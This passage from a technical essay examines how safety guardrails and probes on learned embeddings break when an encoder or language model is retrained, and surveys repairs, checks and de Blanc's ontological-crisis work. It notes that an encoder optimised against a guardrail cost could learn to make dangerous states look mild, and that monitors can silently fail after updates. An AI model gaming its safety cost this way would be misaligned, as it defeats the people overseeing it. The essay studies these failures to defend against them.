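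They prove that each coordinate then equals one world variable, up to order and sign. The proof assumes that the embedding already recovers the variables up to a rotation, that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed values, and that the effects don't cancel out.

The remaining uncertainty can still break a frozen cost. Two variables have two possible orders and four combinations of signs, which makes eight arrangements. The guardrail above is right only in the two arrangements where $z_1$ is the distance with a positive sign. If $z_1$ is the distance with a negative sign, it penalises the robot for being far from people. Still, eight arrangements are easier to check than a continuous range of rotations, which helps with repairs.

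### When the embedding and the world don't match

The theorem assumes that the embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables, but nobody knows how many variables a warehouse has. Klindt and colleagues tested other sizes on a simulated world with eight variables. When the embedding had too few dimensions, the encoder kept some variables almost intact and dropped the others. They did not determine which ones it keeps. If that varies from one training run to the next, a retrained encoder could lose the distance to people, and no rotation would recover it.

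When the embedding had more numbers than it needed, a linear map could still recover the true variables. Embeddings may usually have extra numbers. In one of Wang's models, the embedding's 48 numbers varied as if only about 2.3 of them were independent.

The extra numbers might hold squares and products of the variables, which are the most predictable quantities after the variables themselves. This is an inference from the proof, not a result in the paper. With a regulariser that constrains only spread and correlation, such as VICReg, a third coordinate could hold the standardised square of the distance after one training and of the speed after the next, with the same loss. The squared distance from (−2, 0) to the goal (1, 0) would then be 13.5 in the first embedding and 9 in the second, even if the engineers re-encoded the goal. SIGReg would discourage this, because a squared variable doesn't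 have a bell-shaped distribution.

The data can also violate the theorem's conditions. Klindt and colleagues tested this on images of Reacher, a simulated arm whose state is two joint angles. They used $R^2$ to measure how well a linear function of the angles matched the embedding, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. $R^2$ reached 0.95 when they drew the angles from the bell-shaped distribution that the theorem requires, but was at most 0.50 when they used recordings of an arm controlled by a trained, goal-directed policy.

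The recordings also showed that a single training setting can determine which variables can be read from the embedding. With training pairs one frame apart, a linear readout recovered the first joint with an $R^2$ of 0.71 but the second with −0.03, so a guardrail on the second joint would have had no usable signal. With pairs 16 frames apart, the $R^2$ was 0.63 for the first joint and 0.87 for the second.

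For this reason, Klindt and colleagues recommend training on exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. This is difficult to do in a warehouse, because the recordings that engineers would use for retraining come mostly from robots doing their jobs, and few managers would let a robot move at random among people.

The theorem also doesn't cover actions. Adding a learned predictor to LeJEPA left recovery about the same in the eight-variable test (0.989 without one, 0.987 and 0.988 with two different kinds), but a planner needs predictions that depend on the action.

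### Old memories and cost gradients

The critic's stored records and the cost's gradient could both make retraining worse. These are inferences from the design in LeCun (2022), not measured results.

After a retraining, the critic may still learn from records in the old layout. Suppose the robot once drove fast from an average distance and ended up very close to a person. The memory stores the starting state as (0, 2), its embedding under the first encoder, and links it to a later cost of 1. Under the retrained encoder, (0, 2) means an ordinary speed and a person far away, so the critic learns to expect a high cost there. The situation that actually led to the cost now has the embedding (−2, 0), and the critic learns nothing about it from the old record. Correcting the guardrail formula would not change these records, so the harm lasts until the memory replaces them.

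An encoder trained on the guardrail's gradient could learn to make a dangerous state look mild. When a person is very close and $z_1$ is −2, the guardrail cost is 1, and gradient descent would raise $z_1$. The encoder could then learn to output −1, where the cost is zero, even though the person is just as close.

SIGReg would limit this. As long as $z_1$ keeps its bell-shaped distribution, the average guardrail cost over all the training data stays at about 0.08 under any rotation. But if the agent learns from its current situations, the encoder could lower their cost by raising the cost of others. The nearest measured case involves language models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against a frozen detector moved the model's internal representation across the detector's boundary, although a new detector could still have separated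 the two classes.

Training an encoder to minimise a cost differs from training it to predict rewards, as many agents already do. In *JEDI* (2026), a world model for reinforcement learning, one part of the network predicts rewards from the embedding, and the training losses update the encoder directly. The reward loss measures prediction error, so making a bad situation look good doesn't reduce it, because the prediction is compared with the real reward. An encoder trained to minimise the cost itself can lower its loss this way, since there is no real reward to correct it.

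### How far representations move in practice

Most measurements of this kind come from language models. Researchers train a linear readout, called a probe, on the network's internal representation at one stage of training and apply it unchanged at a later stage. This is a fair stand-in for a frozen cost, although language models are very different from a JEPA planner.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tests how well probes for a text's authorship transfer between base language models and their post-trained versions. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes were scored by $d'$, the separation between two classes in standard deviations. At positions within the text, the average loss in $d'$ was at most 0.15 at every depth of the network. At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only partly, and for one model they were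 close to useless on one set of texts. Whether a readout stays valid after retraining can therefore depend on where in the network's input it is applied.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) covers a more demanding change. The researchers trained a probe on each of four base language models to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probes transferred although the representation had rotated. This may be because a representation with thousands of dimensions can rotate a lot while the one direction the probe uses barely moves. A guardrail on a single direction might also keep working, but nothing in its design would ensure that.

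The evidence closest to a planner is less reassuring. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent with a learned world model, until it mastered a small grid-world game. He then froze its actor (the network that chooses actions from the embedding) and continued training the world model on a second game. In three runs, the frozen actor scored 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 on the first game. An actor that kept training also forgot the game, falling from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12, so freezing offered no protection. Nijjer attributes the frozen actor's failure to changes in the latent space.

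That test discarded the recordings of the first game, which is the harshest condition. When Nijjer kept all old recordings in the training data through a series of four games, the reward predictor kept 99, 106 and 101 per cent of its ability to distinguish rewarded steps from unrewarded ones on the game that the actor always forgot. The embedding still drifted, but the reward predictor had kept training along with the encoder. Nijjer concludes that parts trained together with the encoder follow the drift while frozen parts decay. This is awkward for LeCun's design, because the reward predictor stayed accurate by continuing to train, which an immutable cost may not do. The results come from one agent with 17 million parameters, and Nijjer makes no claim about larger settings.

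In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of further training in all six pairs of small language models tested. The information was still there, since a linear map with an offset, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and full recovery also needed some stretching or skewing in 16 to 64 directions. Stretching and skewing change the distances between embeddings, so if JEPA encoders drifted in the same way, re-encoding the goal would not fully protect a goal cost.

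*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures how drift affects a reward computed from embeddings. The researchers added this reward term when training a language model, and took the embeddings either from a frozen copy of the model or from the model as it changed. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers, was 90.8 per cent with the frozen copy and 87.1 per cent with the changing model. They also cite earlier work in which random drift during training grew with the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, four times as much training moves the embedding twice as far, so slow learning would delay the damage to a frozen cost but not prevent it.

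*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of a language model to predict its performance on later tests. Probes that work on the model's representation kept an AUROC of about 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) until the end of pre-training, while probes that add small changes to the model's own weights fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

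Probes thus keep working after some kinds of further training and fail within a few thousand steps of others. A guardrail can fail even where a probe still works, because it also depends on the absolute values of the scores. Measures such as $d'$ and AUROC reflect only how well the scores separate the two classes, so they stay the same if every score rises by one. The warehouse guardrail has a fixed threshold of −1, and if every $z_1$ rose by one, the cost of having a person very close would fall from 1 to 0.

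No one appears to have tested a frozen guardrail cost after retraining the encoder. JEPA planners usually keep the encoder fixed during use. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) adapts to changes in the world, such as new dynamics, by retraining only the predictor. It freezes both the encoder and the network that scores states so that the planning objective stays fixed. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the world model after each action, but its planning cost is the distance to an encoded goal image, which it can encode again after an update.

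The effect of retraining would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could take a planner with a safety classifier or a decoded-position constraint, retrain its encoder from a new random initialization, and leave the safety component unchanged. In a second run, they could instead continue training the original encoder on new recordings. Counting the dangerous plans that the safety component still catches would show how well it works after each kind of retraining.

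## How can a cost be carried over to a retrained encoder?

The simplest way to protect a frozen cost is to freeze the encoder that produces its input. DINO-WM plans with a frozen image encoder, and JEPA-Shield's designers freeze LeWorldModel before they train anything on top of it. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) studies robotic world models in which the encoder stays frozen and training updates only the network that predicts the next embedding. The same image then always gets the same cost, and the predictions can still improve.

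But the world can change while the encoder stays fixed. Suppose the encoder learned what people look like from recordings in which everyone wore an orange vest, and the warehouse then switches to grey uniforms. The encoder may give a person in grey nearly the same embedding as a shelf, and no later experience will correct the error.

An experiment in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) shows another drawback of freezing. Its agents practise inside a learned world model on a box-pushing puzzle and a navigation task. When the researchers froze the world model after its initial training, the policy increasingly reached situations unlike those in the model's training data, whereas regular updates kept the policy improving. Because they also froze the predicted dynamics, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an outdated encoder.

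Designers can try to prepare an encoder for change before they freeze it. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) trains its world model in simulation under randomly varied conditions, so that its reward predictor should stay accurate when conditions change later. In the warehouse, training on images with varied clothing might similarly keep the cost accurate when clothing changes.

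Another compromise is to keep the old encoder for the guardrail and train a new one for everything else. The guardrail then also needs the old predictor, because it scores imagined states in the old embedding space, so the robot has to run both models. The planner would also recognise things that the guardrail can't, such as a new kind of trolley.

### Refitting the readout from stored labels

Engineers can instead let the encoder change and refit the guardrail after each update. They keep the labelled images, run them through the new encoder, train a new readout with the same loss and settings, and set its threshold again. This hardwires a dataset and a training recipe rather than a function, which is weaker than the immutability LeCun asks for. It still serves much the same purpose if the refitting happens outside the agent's training, so that the agent can't lower its cost by changing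 the readout.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two language models after twelve kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that only sound unsafe. Compressing the model's weights hardly affected them, but after fine-tuning, they lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43 to 54 per cent of test cases. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model and recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, which shows that the information was still there in a form the old probe could not detect.

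The labels define the cost only for situations like those in the images. If the robot was moving slowly in every stored image of a person close by, and fast in every safe image, then a readout of speed would fit the labels as perfectly as a readout of distance. The first training run might produce a readout of distance and the next a readout of speed, because speed happens to be easier to read from the new encoder. The second guardrail would then ignore a person in front of a fast robot, despite its perfect accuracy on the stored labels. To prevent this, the dataset needs images of fast robots near people, which a simulator can supply.

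The company also has to keep the images, since embeddings from the old encoder are no use for training a readout on the new one. Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026) note in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* that privacy rules, storage limits or retention policies can make the raw data unavailable. Images of people getting hurt are valuable for a guardrail, but they are also among the most likely to fall under such rules.

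The engineers also have to re-encode the critic's old records. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning, notes that stored experience also needs new scores whenever a learned reward model changes.

### Mapping the new embedding back to the old one

Without labels, engineers can run the same images through both the old and new encoders and fit a function that maps each image's new embedding to its old one. The planner then passes its predicted embeddings through this function and applies the old cost, unchanged, to the result. The engineers need the old encoder only for the fitting.

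Klindt and colleagues' theorem suggests which function to fit. Under its conditions, two encoders differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the engineers can look for the one that brings the new embeddings closest to the old:

$$Q^\star = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \sum_i \lVert Q z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 = U V^\top, \qquad U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i z_i^{\text{old}} (z_i^{\text{new}})^\top .$$

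The right-hand equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch $\Sigma$ and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Leaving out the stretch gives the best $Q$. Statisticians have used this solution, called orthogonal Procrustes, since the 1960s.

Take the two-variable robot, whose old embedding was (distance, speed) and whose new one is (−speed, distance). Two photographs are enough here. One shows a person somewhat further away than average and has the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), old and new. The other shows a fast robot at an average distance from people, with the embeddings (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The sum in the formula is

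$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is already a rotation, so it is $Q^\star$. When a person is very close, the new embedding is (0, −2). The map sends it back to (−2, 0), and the guardrail cost $\max(0, -1 - z_1)$ returns from 0 to 1.

If the cost uses a linear readout, the engineers can convert the readout instead of every embedding. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that, for any linear map with an offset, they can do this by multiplying the readout's weights by the transpose of the map from the new embedding to the old. This changes the old guardrail's weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the guardrail now uses the second coordinate, which holds the distance.

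Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Embedding Models Meet* that if two encoders give similar dot products, a rotation can approximately align their embeddings. (The dot product of two embeddings, a common measure of similarity, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.) If the root-mean-square difference between the dot products is $\delta$, then after the best rotation the average squared distance between matching embeddings is at most $\sqrt{2D}\,\delta$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates. For standardised embeddings of 192 numbers, dot products are typically about 14 in size. With $\delta = 1$, the bound is 19.6, which is a typical error of 0.32 standard deviations per coordinate if the error spreads evenly. However, a guardrail may depend on a single direction, and the theorem allows much of the error to fall in that direction.

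Real encoders differ by more than a rotation. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares three maps between encoders' embeddings: a rotation, which preserves distances and angles; an unconstrained linear map, which can also undo stretching; and a linear map with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), which is less likely to overfit when there are few images.

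Duan fitted a linear map for each combination of update and network layer, using unlabeled prompts, and applied the old probe through it. All 111 probes that needed repair passed, meaning they recovered at least half of their lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, but the actual recovery was much better than it required. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the recovery came from matching the same prompt in both models.

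However, a guardrail's threshold can be wrong after an update even if its AUROC is still good. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes would flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then updated the language models and mapped the new representations back. The ranking remained good in every case, but with ridge maps, the share of harmless prompts flagged was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases in each of three groups of updates. With rotations, this happened in six, four and three of the nine cases.

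One likely reason is that a least-squares map without the rotation constraint pulls estimates towards the average. Suppose the new embedding accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the old distance coordinate. A state that used to be at −2 then comes out at −1.6 on average, where the guardrail cost is 0.6 instead of 1. A state at −1.2 comes out at −0.96, where the cost is zero. Because extreme states are the ones that trigger a guardrail, this shrinkage mostly weakens it.

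A rotation avoids the shrinkage. Ricci and colleagues used one to map queries from new image-and-text encoders into the spaces of older ones, so that a search engine could keep its old index. The rotation alone was often not good enough. Blending the mapped embedding with the old encoder's own embedding was usually good enough, but this requires running both encoders on every query. A planner could do the same for the robot's current image, but not for an imagined state, which has no image for the old encoder to process.

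Sometimes the engineers have only the old vector for a forbidden state, for example because someone deleted the photograph. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes methods from continual learning that move these vectors into the new space, either by adding an estimate of the average drift or by passing them through a learned map. Adding the same drift to every vector wouldn't work for the two-variable robot, because (−2, 0) has to move by (2, −2) and (1, 0) by (−1, 1).

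DSReg, which leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, could make the map easier to check. If its conditions hold for both the old and new encoders, the engineers would only have to find the coordinate that varies with the distance to people. A few dozen labelled images might be enough for that.

### Training the new encoder to stay compatible

The engineers can also prevent the rotation during training. One way is to penalise the new encoder for giving an image a different embedding from the old one:

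$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{new}}(x) - \mathrm{Enc}_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

For the two-variable robot, the quarter turn would add $4\lambda$ to the loss and the old layout would add nothing. Since the LeJEPA loss is the same for every rotation, even a small $\lambda$ would in theory make the old layout the best one, without making prediction worse. In practice, the penalty also limits changes that the encoder should make, such as to the embedding of a person in a grey uniform.

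The approach comes from image search. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) trains a new model so that its embeddings are comparable with old ones, which avoids re-encoding the whole collection. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) extends this to a series of updates and learns the new embeddings together with a map back to the old ones, so that the map and the new embeddings can adapt to each other.

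Maystre and colleagues compared these methods on 25 million film ratings. They retrained embeddings of users and films for four consecutive months, each time on the previous six months of ratings, and applied the reference version's genre classifiers unchanged. Of the maps fitted after training, a rotation worked better than an unconstrained linear map. Three methods that changed the training itself did better than either: starting from the old embeddings, the penalty above, and a jointly learned map. They also did better than new classifiers trained on the new embeddings, so compatibility did not reduce accuracy on genres here. The rotation was best on a second test, finding similar films.

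These were small embeddings of films, not an encoder for camera images, and the drawbacks may be greater elsewhere. Ricci and colleagues say that compatibility constraints can degrade the new model, so they prefer to fit a map after training.

A series of updates also needs a fixed reference. If each new encoder were kept close only to its predecessor and turned another 10 degrees, the encoder would be 60 degrees from the original after six updates. The guardrail cost of having a person very close would then have fallen from 1 to 0. Maystre and colleagues avoid this by aligning every version to the same reference version.

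Ricci and colleagues also mention a method that keeps the target fixed instead of the encoder. Before any training, the designers assign each class a direction at one corner of a regular geometric figure, and every new encoder is trained to map each class to its corner. A planner's designers could similarly reserve the first coordinate for the distance to the nearest person and train every encoder on labelled images to put it there. As with reward prediction, training the encoder to match labels does not push it to make a dangerous situation look mild.

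### Keeping the cost in physical units

JEPA-Shield's formulas for collisions and jackknifing apply to positions and angles, which mean the same thing after any retraining. The learned readouts that supply those positions do not carry over, and neither does the conformal tube, the margin of error around each predicted position. Kim and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the whole prediction system was fixed independently of the calibration runs. They kept the encoder frozen throughout, so they didn't test an update, but their procedure implies what one would involve:

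1. Retrain the motion readout and the unsafe-region decoder on the stored images and their true positions.
2. Find the largest prediction error in the training runs again, for each quantity and each point in the plan. These errors set the scales of the tube.
3. Run the held-out calibration recordings through the new system and set the width of the tube again.
4. Leave the formulas and the stopping manoeuvre as they are.

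If the new encoder is worse at tracking positions, the tube gets wider. Suppose the largest training error in position is still 0.3 metres, but the calibration multiplier rises from 1.2 to 2. The margin then grows from 0.36 to 0.6 metres, and the planner rejects a path that passes 0.5 metres from a wall. Operators would notice a vehicle that won't park more readily than a guardrail that has stopped responding to people. The unsafe-region decoder has no such tube, so if it misses more hazards after an update, the planner accepts more unsafe paths.

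The labels in this approach are also easier to trust, because anyone who doubts a recorded distance can measure it again. A label for distress can't be checked that way. For a cost without a physical unit, the nearest substitute is refitting from labelled images.

### Testing a carried-over cost

Shire and Kim show why testing a probe's ranking isn't enough. They froze probes and their thresholds and measured them in 18 cases covering 16 public updates to language models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that a probe flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, while its AUROC, a measure of ranking, changed by less than 0.006. In another case, an update to a chat model reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

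They then compared several checks that a company could run after an update. They counted a guardrail as damaged if its false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. The table gives the results as percentages for 156 combinations of probe and network layer.

| Check after the update | Damaged guardrails caught | Undamaged guardrails cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a large fall in AUROC on stored labelled prompts | 2 | 100 |
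| Test whether the distribution of scores has changed at all | 97 | 54 |
| Estimate the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of scores | 92 | 90 |
| Count alarms on stored harmless prompts | 94 | 89 |

The estimate in the third row treats the scores of stored harmless prompts as a bell curve and calculates how much of it lies above the threshold $T$:

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\bigl((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{1 - \Phi\bigl((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)},$$

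where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation before (0) and after (1) the update, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a threshold of 2.33, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 1 per cent of harmless prompts set off an alarm. If the update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the share rises to about 4.8 per cent, so $G$ is close to 5. The check reports damage when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

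Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2 per cent of its target without new labels, but it couldn't restore lost detection. For one Mistral model, the probe caught 39.6 per cent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 per cent after the reset. On a second dataset, the share caught fell from 71.3 to 62.6 per cent. Detection therefore has to be measured again after every recalibration.

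For a planner trained with SIGReg, the engineers' choice of images matters a great deal. The two-variable guardrail has the same overall alarm rate before and after the quarter turn, so counting alarms on unlabelled recordings would not reveal the turn. On images that people have labelled as having nobody too close, the alarm rate rises from 0 to 16 per cent, and on images labelled as having a person too close it falls from 100 to 16 per cent.

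Comparing the embeddings themselves is a poor substitute. When Llama-3-8B became Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity between the two models' representations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer that Shire and Kim tested, but the probe's false alarms roughly tripled. A reasonable test of a carried-over guardrail would look more like this:

1. Set aside labelled images, dangerous ones included, that play no part in fitting the readout, the map or the threshold. If the guardrail catches all of 300 dangerous images, its miss rate on similar images is probably below 1 per cent.
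2. Score the same recordings with the old encoder and cost and with the new pair, and have people look at the images where the two disagree. The old score isn't always the right one, because correcting it may have been the reason for retraining. People should also check a random sample where they agree, since both can be wrong about a grey uniform.
3. Reset the threshold, then measure misses and false alarms on the images set aside.
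4. Run the planner in simulation and inspect the plans that it chooses, since its search can find errors that stored images don't contain.

A company with many guardrails could use predictions to decide which to test first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would break, using only information available before testing. When only 30 per cent of the probes could be rechecked, the model found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simple lookup tables did. Duan recommends using it to set priorities, not to replace testing.

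These tests also assume that someone can test each new encoder before the robot uses it. An agent that learns continuously, as LeCun's would, updates its encoder while using it, so its designers would have to train a separate copy and install it only after it passed.

With any of these repairs, safety depends on whoever keeps the images, labels and old encoder, and on whoever approves the result. Anyone who can edit the stored images can change the threshold, so the agent shouldn't have write access to them or be able to train on the test cases. A more capable AI model could sort the disagreements between old and new scores, but if it learned from similar recordings, it may share the new encoder's mistakes. A person can settle disagreements about distance with a tape measure. For distress, the designers have to choose whose judgement counts, and the people who label images for the next update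 may use a different standard.

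## Is this the same problem as an ontological crisis?

AI theorists were asking how to carry a goal from one model of the world to another years before LeCun's paper. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to model its world. In 2011, de Blanc described the ontological crisis an agent goes through when it replaces its ontology but its goal refers to the old one. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and the agent can no longer tell which states are warm. De Blanc rejects goals defined on percepts, so he looked for a way to translate the goal into the new ontology.

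### Translating a goal by simulation

Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives each old state a number, higher for better states. To score new states, de Blanc builds a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones and applies $U$ to the result. Since a new state may resemble several old ones, $\phi$ gives probabilities, and the new utility is an average:

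$$U'(s) = (U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t).$$

He works this out for models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models have the same actions and observations.

The map $\phi$ should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the new model is the old one with its states renamed, $\phi$ should undo the renaming. If the models also differ slightly in structure, $\phi$ should approximately undo it.

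To find such a map, de Blanc asks each model to simulate the other. This takes a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, convert the new state to an old one with $\phi$, apply the action in the old model, and convert the result back with $\psi$. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same should work in the other direction, and the models should also agree on what the agent will observe. A computer therefore searches for the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

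$$\sum_x \Bigl[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi\, T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \psi) \Bigr] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. It is zero if two distributions match, and infinite if the approximation rules out something that does happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the last two terms that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices, so this version follows de Blanc's prose.)

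$U$ appears nowhere in this expression, so the agent can't choose a translation because it makes the goal easier to reach.

### Four cells become five

An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U$ is 1 for cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

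Intuitively, it should go to the new right end. De Blanc grants that one step short of it might also be defensible, since the corridor is longer than expected. His program searched from ten random starting points and found several local optima. The best one gives this translation:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about a half each | 0 |
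| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. This result depends largely on the observations. If the map sent new cell 5 only to old cell 3, the old model would predict that the agent sees neither end there, but the agent always sees the right end, so the divergence would be infinite.

The middle of the corridor fits less well because four cells can't fully simulate five. If the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right, it reaches new cell 4. The simulation starts in old cell 2 or 3 with equal probability and ends up in old cell 3 or 4. Old cell 4 translates back to new cell 5, and old cell 3 translates to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The simulation gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.36 and wrongly puts the agent at the right end half the time.

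This matters for goals in the middle. If the goal had been old cell 3, the new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the agent would go to new cell 4. Old cell 3 was both third from the left and next to last. The translation keeps the second description, though nobody told the agent which one its designers meant.

### Objections from readers

De Blanc's paper got a mixed reception from commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many early discussions of AI safety took place. One agreed that the problem was important but thought that it involved so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another liked the idea of mutual simulation but asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc states which distribution he treats as the true one, but not why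 he prefers this measure.

A later objection was that an agent rarely needs to compute $\phi$, because the evidence for a new theory usually comes with a translation. For example, special relativity changed the range of possible velocities and specified how to combine velocities within the new range.

The same critic worried that $U \circ \phi$ would be too coarse. Suppose an agent values positions 0 to 9 by their number, then learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If $\phi$ rounds down, positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3, and the agent has no reason to move from 30 to 39. A reply pointed out that $\phi$ gives probabilities and can change smoothly from one position to the next. This happens in the corridor, where old cells worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give new cells worth 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

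The most fundamental objection was that some agents would never have the crisis. If an agent's beliefs and utility function share an ontology, and the agent can only consider hypotheses in that ontology, it cannot switch to another. It either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to explain its observations in the old terms. Its utility function still applies, but may no longer mean what its designers intended.

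Eliezer Yudkowsky describes such an agent in *ontology identification*, a tutorial on Arbital, his site for explaining alignment problems. The agent is a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms and tries to make as much diamond as possible. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left is that a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in our universe.

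Freezing a planner's encoder has a similar effect on a much smaller scale. A frozen encoder that represents a person in a grey uniform as a shelf has no other category available, and the guardrail still works correctly for shelves. If engineers retrain the encoder, the planner does abandon its old ontology, so the objection doesn't apply.

### How a retrained encoder differs

De Blanc starts from an ontology that its programmers understand. They assign utilities to its states by hand, which he expects to be possible for an ontology they designed, but not necessarily for one that an agent learned from experience. A learned embedding has the grounding problem even before the first retraining, since nobody could read the distance to a person from it. However, only $U$ depends on the programmers' understanding. The search for $\phi$ compares two models without interpreting either, so if labels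 have grounded a cost in the first embedding, the search could in principle carry that cost to the next.

De Blanc writes that his requirement for models that differ only in the names of their states "may seem irrelevant", since an agent would have no need to change from one to the other. He includes it mainly to motivate the case of nearly identical models. For a retrained encoder, however, models that differ only in state names are the central case, because under the conditions of Klindt and colleagues' theorem the new embedding is a rotated or reflected copy of the old one.

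In that idealised world, the transition terms in de Blanc's criterion can't find the rotation. All the variables change over time in the same way, so a rotated copy of the world behaves exactly like the original, and each model simulates the other perfectly under any rotation. The observation terms have to find the right one. (Actions would also help, because braking changes the robot's speed directly and its distance only through the speed.)

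Engineers can use the observations more easily than de Blanc's agent can, by fitting a map to pairs of embeddings of the same images, as in the orthogonal Procrustes repair. De Blanc's method doesn't need pairs, but it searches over whole matrices of states. He says it is intractable for large ontologies, and he leaves continuous models for later work. He also leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors change, which is a common reason for retraining. After a camera upgrade, the old encoder can't process the new images properly, so the engineers would need to mount both cameras side by side for a while to collect pairs.

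The most dangerous difference is that a frozen cost can fail without stopping the planner. De Blanc's agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan, because its utility is undefined on the new states. A frozen cost takes in 192 numbers and returns one, whatever the 192 numbers mean. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), reproduces a ranking of crises by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. In this ranking, an agent that can no longer make sense of the world poses no danger. The maximum danger comes from a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change. The two-variable guardrail's failure is similarly hard to detect, because the guardrail goes off as often after the rotation as before.

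### Finding carbon again

The closest match to the retraining problem is what AI safety researchers call ontology identification. In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the parts of a world model that correspond to the things a goal refers to, when the model may describe the world in other terms.

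Yudkowsky's tutorial isolates the difficulty by choosing a goal that seems easy to define, since diamond is carbon in which each atom is bound to four other carbon atoms. But physics may turn out to have a level below the one in the definition, as it did below atoms. The programmer also has to find carbon among the "mysterious ones and zeroes" of the AI's model, perhaps by showing it graphite and diamonds and watching which parts respond. If the AI then revises its representation to save computing time, the programmer has to find carbon again.

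The second problem is LeCun's. The tutorial predicts that it would arise as soon as an AI began revising its representations, long before the AI discovered new physics, and that only an agent with fixed representations of everything it should care about could avoid it entirely. Retraining an encoder is such a revision, and freezing the encoder avoids the problem.

A companion page, also called *ontology identification*, lists some approaches, and several have counterparts in work on embeddings:

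- Write a program that can recognise diamond in the model, and run it again after every change. Refitting a readout from stored labels does this for embeddings.
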